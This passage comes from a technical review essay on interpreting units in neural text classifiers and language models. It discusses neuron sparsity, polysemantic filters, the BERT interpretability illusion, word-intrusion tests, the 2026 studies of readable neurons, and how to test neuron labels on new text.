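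Another check is to shuffle the labels. Each test document gets the predicted class of some other document, and the procedure finds the capsule with the largest weight to that class. A capsule for basketball should have the largest weight to Sports less often when most of the documents in that row are about other topics. If it has the largest weight as often as before, the large count in its cell reflects a fixed link between the capsule and the class. A stricter check shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. Words then no longer correlate with classes, so any sparsity that remains in the matrix must come from the architecture and the counting rule.

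The last check is to retrain with other random seeds. Wang and colleagues interpreted one trained network for each dataset, so we can't tell whether a second one would have produced a similar matrix. Capsule numbering is arbitrary, so capsule 7 in one run may correspond to capsule 21 in the next. Comparing effective numbers and word lists between runs therefore makes more sense than comparing columns. Even five runs would help, though Rönnqvist and colleagues used 100 for their class lists.

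None of this shows that the published matrices are artefacts. A network with truly specialized capsules would also produce a sparse matrix and would pass all three checks.

### Neurons that respond to very little

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) provides better evidence that some units in large language models respond to few inputs. It studies OPT, a family of open models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters, and looks at neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. In OPT these neurons output exactly zero unless their input is positive, so no threshold is needed to decide whether one has responded.

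In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons stayed at zero across over 20 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, court opinions and computer code. Larger models generally had more of these *dead* neurons, and their other neurons responded less often. Nearly all of this sparsity was in the first half of each network, and the second half had practically no dead neurons.

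A dead neuron may be useless, or it may respond to something too rare to occur in the sample. Voita and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two. They suggest that early layers deal with simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons for each pattern to have its own. Later layers would have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so none would be idle.

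The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Unlike the rest of the family, it applies a rescaling step after each block instead of before it. Voita and colleagues think this is why it has no dead neurons, although they did not retrain it to check. If they are right, a minor design choice can remove this kind of sparsity, so one can't assume that a classifier has it.

Some of the living neurons were *token detectors*. These neurons responded at least 95% of the time when one of their tokens appeared, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of their responses. Voita and colleagues initially allowed each neuron at most five triggering tokens. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Most of them detected variants of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". No layer detected more than about 1,500 different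 tokens, but the layers mostly detected different ones, for a total of more than 10,000. When Voita and colleagues raised the limit to 50 triggers, they also found neurons that detect three-token sequences, and the number of sequences detected jumped at 30 billion parameters.

A word summary describes almost everything that activates a token detector, but it can still mislead about what the neuron does. One detector for "school" and its variants made "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely as the next word, but made "school" less likely. More than 80% of the detectors similarly reduced the probability of the words that activated them, which makes sense because the model has to move on from the current word to the next one.

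Some neurons had low response rates because they responded only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text contained. A word list for one of these neurons would consist of words that tend to open documents, and a reader could easily mistake them for words about a topic.

A layer's sparsity also varies with the input word. Saphra and Lopez (2019) found that a recurrent language model's activations are more concentrated in a few units when the input word is frequent. If the same is true of classifiers, very common words will fill the lists of a few units instead of spreading across all of them, which is another reason to correct for base rates.

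### How few neurons a behaviour needs

Whether an answer depends on few units is a separate question, which one can test by switching the others off. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. The task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the gap between the scores of the two verb forms and estimated how much each neuron contributed to it. Then they kept the top contributors, fixed all the other neurons at their average activations, and measured how much of the gap remained.

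About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it, so the other neurons could not do the job without them. The result covers only four sentence patterns, and the attention layers kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The result is still strong evidence because the test measures the effect on the output instead of counting winners.

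Sparsity also depended on which numbers counted as units. A feed-forward layer computes neuron activations, then mixes them into an output vector. With the same scoring method, sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of output-vector entries. A better scoring method made the neuron sets about as small as sets of sparse autoencoder features, which earlier researchers had adopted partly because they thought neurons were too entangled to use. If a class seems to depend on hundreds of units, the researcher may therefore be measuring at the wrong point in the network.

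Even so, 200 is a lot to read. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Arora and colleagues' method found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer in five cases out of six, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, which is good evidence for the groups. But this account doesn't describe the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

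In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues measured sparsity for each token across all kinds of text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

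inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. The share fell with size in each of the four families of ordinary, non-expert models. In the Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the *number* it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For someone who has to read word lists, the number matters more than the percentage. The 92.2% figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the Qwen model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule.

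inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, because only a few different tokens activated them strongly. When they grouped the tokens in two models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens before measuring. They have not yet run this check on the Qwen model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. The frequency matrix has a similar weakness, because it sorts the documents by predicted class before counting words.

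### Training a sparse final layer

Instead of hoping that a classifier relies on few units, one can force it to. Wong and colleagues took trained networks, left their units alone, and replaced the final layer that turns activations into class scores. Their fitting method, the *elastic net*, adds a penalty on the new layer's weights $\beta$ to the usual prediction error:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2 + \alpha \sum_i |\beta_i|\right)$$

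The penalty's absolute-value term sets many weights to exactly zero, and its squared term keeps the solution stable when several units carry similar information. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units with nonzero weights. Wong and colleagues fitted the layer for 100 values of $\lambda$ and chose the sparsest version whose accuracy on held-out data was within five percentage points of the best.

For image classifiers with 2,048 units and 1,000 classes, accuracy stayed close to the original with only 20 to 30 units per class. Some classifiers of toxic comments needed fewer than ten of BERT's 768 units. The table gives accuracies on five text tasks, where guessing would score about 50%. "Dense" is the original final layer, and "top five" means the classifier could use only the five units with the largest weights. Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT are published classifiers of online comments.

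| Task | Dense, all units | Dense, top five | Sparse, all units | Sparse, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 | 53.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| Toxic comments, Toxic-BERT | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Insults, Toxic-BERT | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |
| Severe toxicity, Toxic-BERT | 71.5 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Threats, Debiased-BERT | 77.5 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 50.0 |

In the sentiment classifier, five word clouds explain nearly all of the decision, while the five largest weights of the original layer explain almost none of it. Interpreting an ordinary classifier through its most heavily weighted units can therefore mislead.

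Accuracy losses vary more than the best rows suggest. Accuracy rose on one of the 13 text tasks and fell on the other twelve, by 0.7 to 8.5 points, with a typical loss of about 4. On three tasks, the classifier scored exactly 50% when it used only the top five units of the sparse layer. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, that usually means it gave every comment the same label. Dropping the other units may have shifted the total score past the cut-off, in which case the five units could still carry useful information. Refitting the constant term would show whether this happened.

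The sparse layers did help to find a fault. Debiased-BERT's training was meant to stop it from treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the word clouds for units that counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that this version had correctly identified changed its output to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original dense classifier labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic, so it had the same weakness, but this was harder to see in its dense layer.

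Wong and colleagues also tested whether people understand a sparse layer better, but only with images. Crowd workers saw pictures of what activates five of the units used for an unnamed class, along with the units' weights. They then guessed which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, while chance would give 33.3%.

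Coverage probably explains part of that gap. The sparse layer used 39 units per class on average, so five of them reveal a fair amount about the decision, whereas five units from a dense layer reveal very little, however clear each one is. Another of their experiments tested clarity more directly. Shown images that strongly activate a unit, workers could identify a common pattern in 20% more cases when the unit came from the sparse layer. Since both layers draw on the same units, the penalty seems to favour ones that are easier to name. Nobody in the study tried to predict a text classifier from its word clouds, so we don't yet know whether the advantage carries over to word summaries.

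### Fewer units can still have several meanings

A short list of units is quicker to read, but each unit on it may still be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated patterns. The penalty can even encourage this. If sports stories are mostly about football or tennis, a layer can give one weight to a unit that responds to both, or separate weights to two units that each respond to one. The penalty is usually smaller for the single weight. This is harmless for football and tennis, but the penalty can also favor a unit that responds to both "football" and the name of a newspaper that happens to print many sports stories.

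Several researchers argued in late 2026 that mixed units are less common than the field had assumed, at least in language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main role if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in their model have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, but some are polysemantic. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure with a labelling study.

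These findings are mainly about what neurons do in the network, which may look much tidier than what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's computation at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, even though single neurons often respond to several unrelated inputs. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). In both cases it pushes the model towards the answer "John". A list of the words that activate this neuron would mix computer security with scripture, and might not include "John". Both activations are also negative, so a procedure that collects only the highest activations would miss them.

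## Reading a word list as the meaning of a unit

A word list records which words are frequent when a unit responds. A label such as "sporting victories" implies more: that the unit responds to sporting victories however they are worded, and to little else. In the four-headline example, unit A's list began with "wins", "gold" and "medal". If the label is right, the unit should respond to "Kenyan triumphs in Boston" and stay inactive for "Labour wins by-election". Neither can be inferred from the list, and the unit could easily respond to the by-election headline because "wins" received the most credit.

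A reader who labels a unit from its word list makes three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: that the unit responds to one pattern, that the corpus resembles the text the label will be applied to, and that the reader has found a theme in the words instead of imposing one.

### Several patterns in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether a convolutional filter detects a single family of phrases. They had noticed that a filter's highest-scoring phrases in their corpus rarely scored highly in every slot. They reasoned that either different phrases relied on different slots or some slots served to exclude words.

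To check the first possibility, they described each n-gram by its *slot activation vector*, the list of its slot scores. Two phrases can have the same total and very different vectors. They collected the vectors of all n-grams above the filter's threshold and grouped them with Mean Shift, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. One filter, from a network trained on Yelp reviews, split into two clusters:

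| Phrase | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Total | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 1 |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 1 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | 1 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 2 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 2 |

The first cluster, with 83% of the n-grams, contains praise that builds up to a positive word in the third slot. The other 17% begin with phrases like "go wrong" and get most of their score from the first two slots. "Go wrong" activates a filter for positive reviews because Yelp reviewers nearly always use it in "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong".

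A plain word count could badly misrepresent this filter. If nearly all the n-grams in the smaller cluster begin with "go wrong", each of those two words occurs in about 17% of the filter's n-grams. The larger cluster contains many different adverbs and adjectives, perhaps none of them that frequent. "Go" and "wrong" could then top the list, and a reader would conclude that a filter for praise detects complaints. Listing whole phrases separately for each cluster avoids this mistake.

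It is less clear that the filter is polysemantic, since both clusters are praise and arguably serve one role. Jacovi and colleagues print only this example and don't report how many of their filters split, so the experiment shows that a filter can have several patterns but not how common this is.

### Phrases that a filter suppresses

The second possibility, that some slots exclude words, was also true. Jacovi and colleagues took a filter's highest-scoring phrases and searched the n-grams below its threshold for ones that differed from these by a single word. In a network trained on reviews of electronics, "'m really pleased" scored 9.50 but "'m not pleased" only 4.24, because "really" contributes 1.86 in the second slot and "not" contributes −3.40. "Is surprisingly good" scored 9.42 and "is not good" 1.70.

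They separate these cases from phrases that score low only because they lack a strong word. "'m really upset" scores 3.31, mostly because it loses the 5.05 that "pleased" contributed. "'m not pleased" still contains "pleased", but "not" cancels much of its effect.

The word "not" is part of what the filter has learned, but it will hardly ever appear in the filter's word list. The count includes only the n-gram that max-pooling selects, and phrases whose activation is lowered by "not" are seldom selected. A reader who sees "pleased", "useful" and "satisfied" in the list would wrongly expect the filter to respond strongly to "is not useful".

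Jacovi and colleagues suggest a fuller summary of each filter, with the class it supports, its threshold, and the top phrases of each cluster next to their suppressed versions. This improves on a word cloud but takes much longer to read. The extra time matters little for their networks of 10 or 50 filters, but it matters a great deal for a transformer.

### Patterns that the top examples miss

Clustering can only find patterns in phrases someone has collected. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, constructed new phrases instead. They rebuilt Kádár and colleagues' network for image captions, which predicts words in one half and pictures in the other and is not a classifier.

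The search for a five-word phrase started with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary at each position. It then adjusted the weights step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit, while a gradually changing setting pushed each mixture towards a single word. For the unit called "race", the best phrase in the captions was "finish line at a horse", which had an activation of 9.45. The constructed phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the spelling comes from the captions), reached 13.32. It added motorbikes to the horse racing that the corpus search had found.

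This is weak evidence of a mixed unit. The unit belongs to the layer that predicts words, and its activation is the network's score for "race" as the next word, so we already know its role. Horses and motorbikes are both sensible clues that "race" comes next. The failure came from looking only at the single best phrase, and a list of the top hundred might well have included motorbikes.

The method was more informative about grammar. Phrases from the corpus contain words like "a" and "in" because captions do. The phrases constructed for the half of the units that predicts pictures rarely contained such words, which suggests that those units ignore them. A word list made from captions would include these words unless someone corrected for their base rate. But nobody writes phrases like the constructed ones, so they can reveal responses that never matter in practice.

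Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave up on finding one meaning for each unit. In their recurrent networks, a word typically changed almost every unit, and a unit could respond strongly to many words. Their tool, RNNVis, computes the average change in unit $j$ when the network reads word $w$, over all $n_w$ occurrences of the word:

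$$\hat s_j(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \left(h_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)}\right)$$

This gives a table of words and units. A *co-clustering* algorithm then groups the words and units simultaneously, matching each group of units with a group of words. In one network with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar changes, while "for" produced a very different one. One of the word groups consisted roughly of prepositions.

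Interpreting units in groups makes sense when a function is spread across many units. But the algorithm puts every unit in exactly one group, so a unit with two unrelated roles still gets only one set of words. When RNNVis lists words for a single unit, it ranks them by the absolute change in activation, so words that raise the activation are mixed with words that lower it. Ming and colleagues point out that in sentiment analysis, a unit that encodes positive sentiment with positive values will probably encode negative sentiment with negative ones. Its list could then contain both "delicious" and "awful", although two separate lists would be easy to interpret.

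### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) report the best-known test of the second assumption, that the corpus is representative, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base without training it further. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer and treated each number as a neuron. For a given neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most.

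On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs, including some by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported historical events, and those from the novels described characters taking things out of coats and briefcases. Each list looked coherent and, on its own, would have justified a different label.

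To find out how general this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. They also judged the top ten for *random directions*, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
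| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. That figure seems to rest on few neurons, since the published counts include only five to eight sets per corpus. The result for random directions is more striking, because if an arbitrary mixture of neurons gives lists as coherent as a single neuron's, a coherent list is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful part of the network.

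Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. The four corpora occupy different regions, so a different topic lies furthest out in each. A simple classifier could tell from the vectors which corpus most sentences came from. A few unusual sentences also recurred among the top activations, including a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that appeared there for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted, however, when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of Quora questions.

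In another analysis, closer to word counting, they divided the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. They tested all 768 neurons with 915 words. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora.

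Of all pairs, 7.4% had a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages, but only 5.9% had it in the same direction. In about one in five of the pairs with a trend in both, the word became more common as the neuron's activation rose in one corpus and less common in the other.

Still, 1.9% is about 13,000 pairs, far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do have a stable relationship with some words. The words most often involved were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are", many of which a stop-word filter would delete from the list. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) goes further than these data when it takes the illusion to mean that none of the apparent concepts reflects what a neuron encodes.

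### Checks on the choice of corpus

A team that wants to know how its classifier handles AG News can summarize the units on that dataset, and "detects company results in AG News" may be a good description of a unit. The label becomes unreliable when someone drops "in AG News" and uses it to predict the classifier's behaviour on social media posts.

An easy precaution is to summarize each unit on several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and reported that the top examples for its neurons came from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations occurred in only one kind of text. Finding examples from at least two of many datasets is a weak test, and comparing separate lists for each dataset would be a stronger one.

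An explanation that fits the text it was written from can fail on new text from the same source. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights, which are smaller components than units. They had a language model write short rules describing where in a text a weight mattered, then scored the rules by switching the weight off and on. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, 12.0% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed on the text it was written from. On new text from the same distribution, 5.0% did, and only 0.4% passed reliably over ten further samples.

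In a model trained so that about 99% of its weights are zero, the corresponding figures were 37.3%, 35.3% and 15.0%. The procedure was the same, so the difference must come largely from the models, and the explanations for the ordinary model were much less stable. But the rules could only refer to nearby words, so some of the failures may involve weights that respond to meaning or to longer stretches of text.

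### Readers who find themes

In the BERT experiment, both annotators found a pattern in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, but at least one did in 52%. A researcher working alone to interpret word lists is in the position of a single annotator. The annotators also differed widely, with one recording 23 patterns in 40 sets and another recording 40 patterns in 25 sets. Some of these patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

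Topic model researchers faced this problem earlier. A topic model sorts the words of a corpus into topics according to which words tend to occur in the same documents, and presents each topic as a ranked list of words, much like a word summary. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) objected in *Reading Tea Leaves* that people assumed these topics were meaningful, and designed large user studies to measure whether they were.

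Their main test is *word intrusion*. Slides by Mayhew (2013), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, set out the steps:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another one.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people to find the intruder.

If the five words have a common theme, the intruder is easy to spot. Almost everyone would pick "shares" from "medal, coach, shares, semifinal, marathon, striker", but they would have to guess with "again, medal, Tuesday, shares, large, coach". The score is the fraction of people who find the intruder, which would average one in six if everyone guessed. The intruder is a prominent word in another topic, so people can't identify it merely because it is rare.

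The test is useful because nobody has to judge whether a list "makes sense". Anyone can find a theme in six random words, but that theme is unlikely to exclude the intruder. Topic models were usually judged by how well they predicted unseen text, but Chang and colleagues found that models that did better on this measure could have less meaningful topics.

The same test works for units, but some meaningless lists can pass by chance. Suppose eight people judge the list for each of 30 filters, and a list passes if at least four of them find the intruder. If people guess independently, a meaningless list passes about 3% of the time, so about one of 30 meaningless lists would pass. With 768 units whose lists are all meaningless, more than 20 would pass.

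*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a famous error of this kind. In 2009, researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain responses, because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Word summaries should also be tested on an untrained copy of the classifier. If its lists score nearly as well on word intrusion as those from the trained one, the themes come from the corpus and the counting method.

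If the five words come from a unit that supports Sports and the intruder comes from one that supports Business, people can spot the intruder just by recognizing the class. Taking the intruder from another Sports unit would test whether the first unit has a theme of its own.

Even a perfect score only shows that the listed words belong together. For the Yelp filter above, the top five words might all be praise while "go wrong" ranks tenth, and the test would miss the second pattern. It also doesn't show whether the unit responds when other words express the same theme. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking crowd workers which class each filter's word cloud supported.

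### The 2026 case for readable neurons

By 2023, many researchers had concluded that interpreting single neurons was hopeless, at least in large networks. Anthropic (2023) cited the standard example of a polysemantic unit, a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls that in the same year, the median neuron in Anthropic's small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

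Cammarata's essay of October 2026 argues nearly the opposite, estimating that about 90% of neurons have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% of sides have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron can therefore have unrelated jobs on its two sides and still count as readable on both.

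The newer figures are much higher partly because Cammarata used newer models and better tools, and partly because of what counts as one job. According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem mixed grew from a single pattern. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone reading only a list of its words might well call it polysemantic.

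Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This could be one theme or three, depending on how far down the list one reads and how broadly one defines a theme. Cammarata admits this and offers the percentage only as a rough guide. By the same standard, the Yelp filter that responds to "so grateful" and "go wrong" would probably count as having one function.

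Tigges and colleagues provide firmer evidence because their descriptions can be used to make predictions. Research agents studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described them in plain language. Given only the description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The test was easy, though, because the comparison was with random text. A model given the description "sport" will distinguish the passages that most activate a neuron from random ones even if the neuron responds only to tennis.

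A harder test used the description to simulate a neuron's activation word by word. In the range of strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents' descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This partly answers Poerner and colleagues' worry that a corpus search reveals only some of what a unit responds to.

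Shone and Dunlap's case is less helpful to anyone reading word lists. They list the BERT illusion among the reasons researchers abandoned neurons, but their 1% figure concerns what neurons contribute to the output, so it doesn't directly answer that objection. The automated description of what activates their "John" neuron doesn't mention John. If readable neurons are often like this one, a better summary of a unit would list the words it makes more likely, and the words that activate it would be secondary.

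The dispute over data also continues. Replying to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises their work but points out that one purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that holds across 10 billion tokens of ordinary text is much better supported than one from a single Quora dataset, but it may still fail in the unusual cases that people most want to predict.

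### Reading the two sides separately

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a neuron that shows why the sign of the activation matters. It belongs to a small language model that was trained on simple stories and has about 98% of its weights set to zero. The neuron's activation averages −2.0. The highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are".

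The usual procedure, which ranks words by high activation, would correctly label this neuron "verbs of speech". Ranking by absolute value, as RNNVis does, would put "is" and "are" first, because 7.2 is further from zero than 3.9. Two separate lists would be clear, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the neuron also detects "is" and "are".

These values were measured before the neuron's activation function, GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron outputs about −0.05 for an input of −2.0, and practically zero for an input of −7. So the rest of the network receives a strong signal for "whispered" and essentially the same near-zero signal for "is" as for an average word.

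Negative values matter in some other designs. Neurons in Qwen and Llama models multiply two numbers, so their output can be strongly negative, as with the "John" neuron. It therefore helps to check whether negative values reach the next layer before making a second list of words for them. They never do for the filters in Jacovi and colleagues' networks, which replace negative values with zero.

The speech-verb neuron's weights also make its low activation on "is" and "are" harder to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights. Six raise the activation on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven more respond to commas and full stops. These seven explain much of the low activation on "is" and "are", which tend to come just after punctuation in these stories,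 so the two words are at the bottom of the list partly because of the punctuation before them.

### The gap between language models and classifiers

All of the 2026 evidence about text comes from models that predict the next word, mostly Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. These models are very different from a convolutional classifier with 30 filters trained on one task.

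The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older model, with architectural improvements and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had broader units, such as one neuron for all kinds of car, rather than units that mixed unrelated things. If small text classifiers behave the same way, their filters should cover broad groups such as "praise", which fits the Yelp example. But the result depended on the architecture, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a text classifier.

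A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), uses single neurons of language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is good evidence that some neurons track a useful category, but we can infer little from it about the units inside the trained classifiers.

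For classifiers built on BERT, the older warning is still more relevant than the 2026 studies, because they examined different kinds of unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the entries of BERT's final output vector, which Wong and colleagues also summarized with word clouds. The 2026 studies looked at neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where Arora and colleagues found far sparser explanations than in output vectors. Qwen's feed-forward neurons could therefore be readable even if the apparent meanings of BERT's output units are illusory. Training BERT as a classifier may make its output units more consistent, since they then serve a single task. One could test this by repeating the four-corpus experiment on BERT before and after training it on AG News and comparing how often a unit's apparent meaning changes.

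## Testing the words on new text and switching units off

Someone who labels unit A in the toy network "sporting victories" probably believes that sentences about sporting victories activate the unit while most others don't, and that the unit affects the prediction. Either belief can be true while the other is false. A unit could respond only to sporting victories but barely affect the prediction because its weights are near zero for every class. Another unit could contribute half of the Sports score even though its label is a poor description of what activates it.

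New sentences can test the first belief. Testing the second takes *ablation*, which means switching the unit off to see how the output changes. One test can't replace the other, as the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in a recurrent network shows. They thought it held enough information to predict whether a review was positive. According to *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removing that neuron barely affected a sentiment classifier's performance and could even improve it. The classifier worked better with 100 random neurons than with the sentiment neuron.

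### New sentences for an AG News classifier

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, tested labels for the neurons of an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, which classified AG News with 90% accuracy. They studied its last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons. The approach comes from image classification, where Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, labelled neurons and checked the labels on pictures from Google. For text, the procedure has five steps:

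1. Run the 7,600 test items through the network and find each neuron's highest activation.
2. Put the items that reach at least 80% of that maximum in a positive set, and those at 20% or less in a negative set. Items in between go in neither.
3. Take the terms with the highest TF-IDF scores in the positive set and drop those that are also common in the negative set.
4. Look up the remaining terms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and use their most common noun senses as the label.
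5. Have GPT-4 write 20 "target" sentences that contain the label's concepts and 20 "non-target" sentences that don't.

The first test used half of the sentences, and the second used the other half. A label passed if at least eight of ten target sentences raised the neuron's activation above 80% of its maximum. Eleven neurons were excluded beforehand because they never activated or their terms had no noun in WordNet. Das and colleagues report that 31 of the other 53 passed the first test, although their full table lists 32. Of those that passed, 25 also passed the second test, and for 23 of these the target sentences produced significantly higher activations than the non-target ones.

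That is a respectable result for an automatic procedure, and new sentences are a better test than the documents that produced the label. But ten sentences is a small sample. A neuron that really responds to 70% of target sentences would pass one such test 38% of the time.

The labels are a bigger concern. Seven of the 25 neurons have the same three words, "iraq", "baghdad" and "gaza_strip", in varying order. There are only 11 different labels, and nearly all suggest a whole class. Based on the words, I would assign seven neurons to World, seven to Sports, eight to Sci/Tech and three to Business.

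The test can't show that these neurons detect anything narrower than their class. The non-target sentences only had to avoid the label's concepts, so a neuron that responds to world news in general would pass easily with the label "Iraq, Baghdad, Gaza Strip". Non-target sentences about an election in Kenya or a flood in Bangladesh would be a harder and more useful comparison.

The WordNet step also introduces errors. Two neurons received the label "oil, lipid, monetary_value". "Lipid" is WordNet's category for oil as a greasy substance, but the news items were presumably about oil prices. Both neurons passed the first test but failed the second.

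### A statistic that doesn't fit the percentages

To compare target and non-target sentences, Das and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which looks only at the order of the activations. With ten sentences of each kind there are 100 pairs. $U$ is the number of pairs in which the non-target sentence has the higher activation, and a tie counts as half. If the label made no difference, $U$ would average 50, and the z-score measures how far it falls from that:

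$$z = \frac{U - 50}{\sqrt{10 \cdot 10 \cdot 21 / 12}} = \frac{U - 50}{13.23}$$

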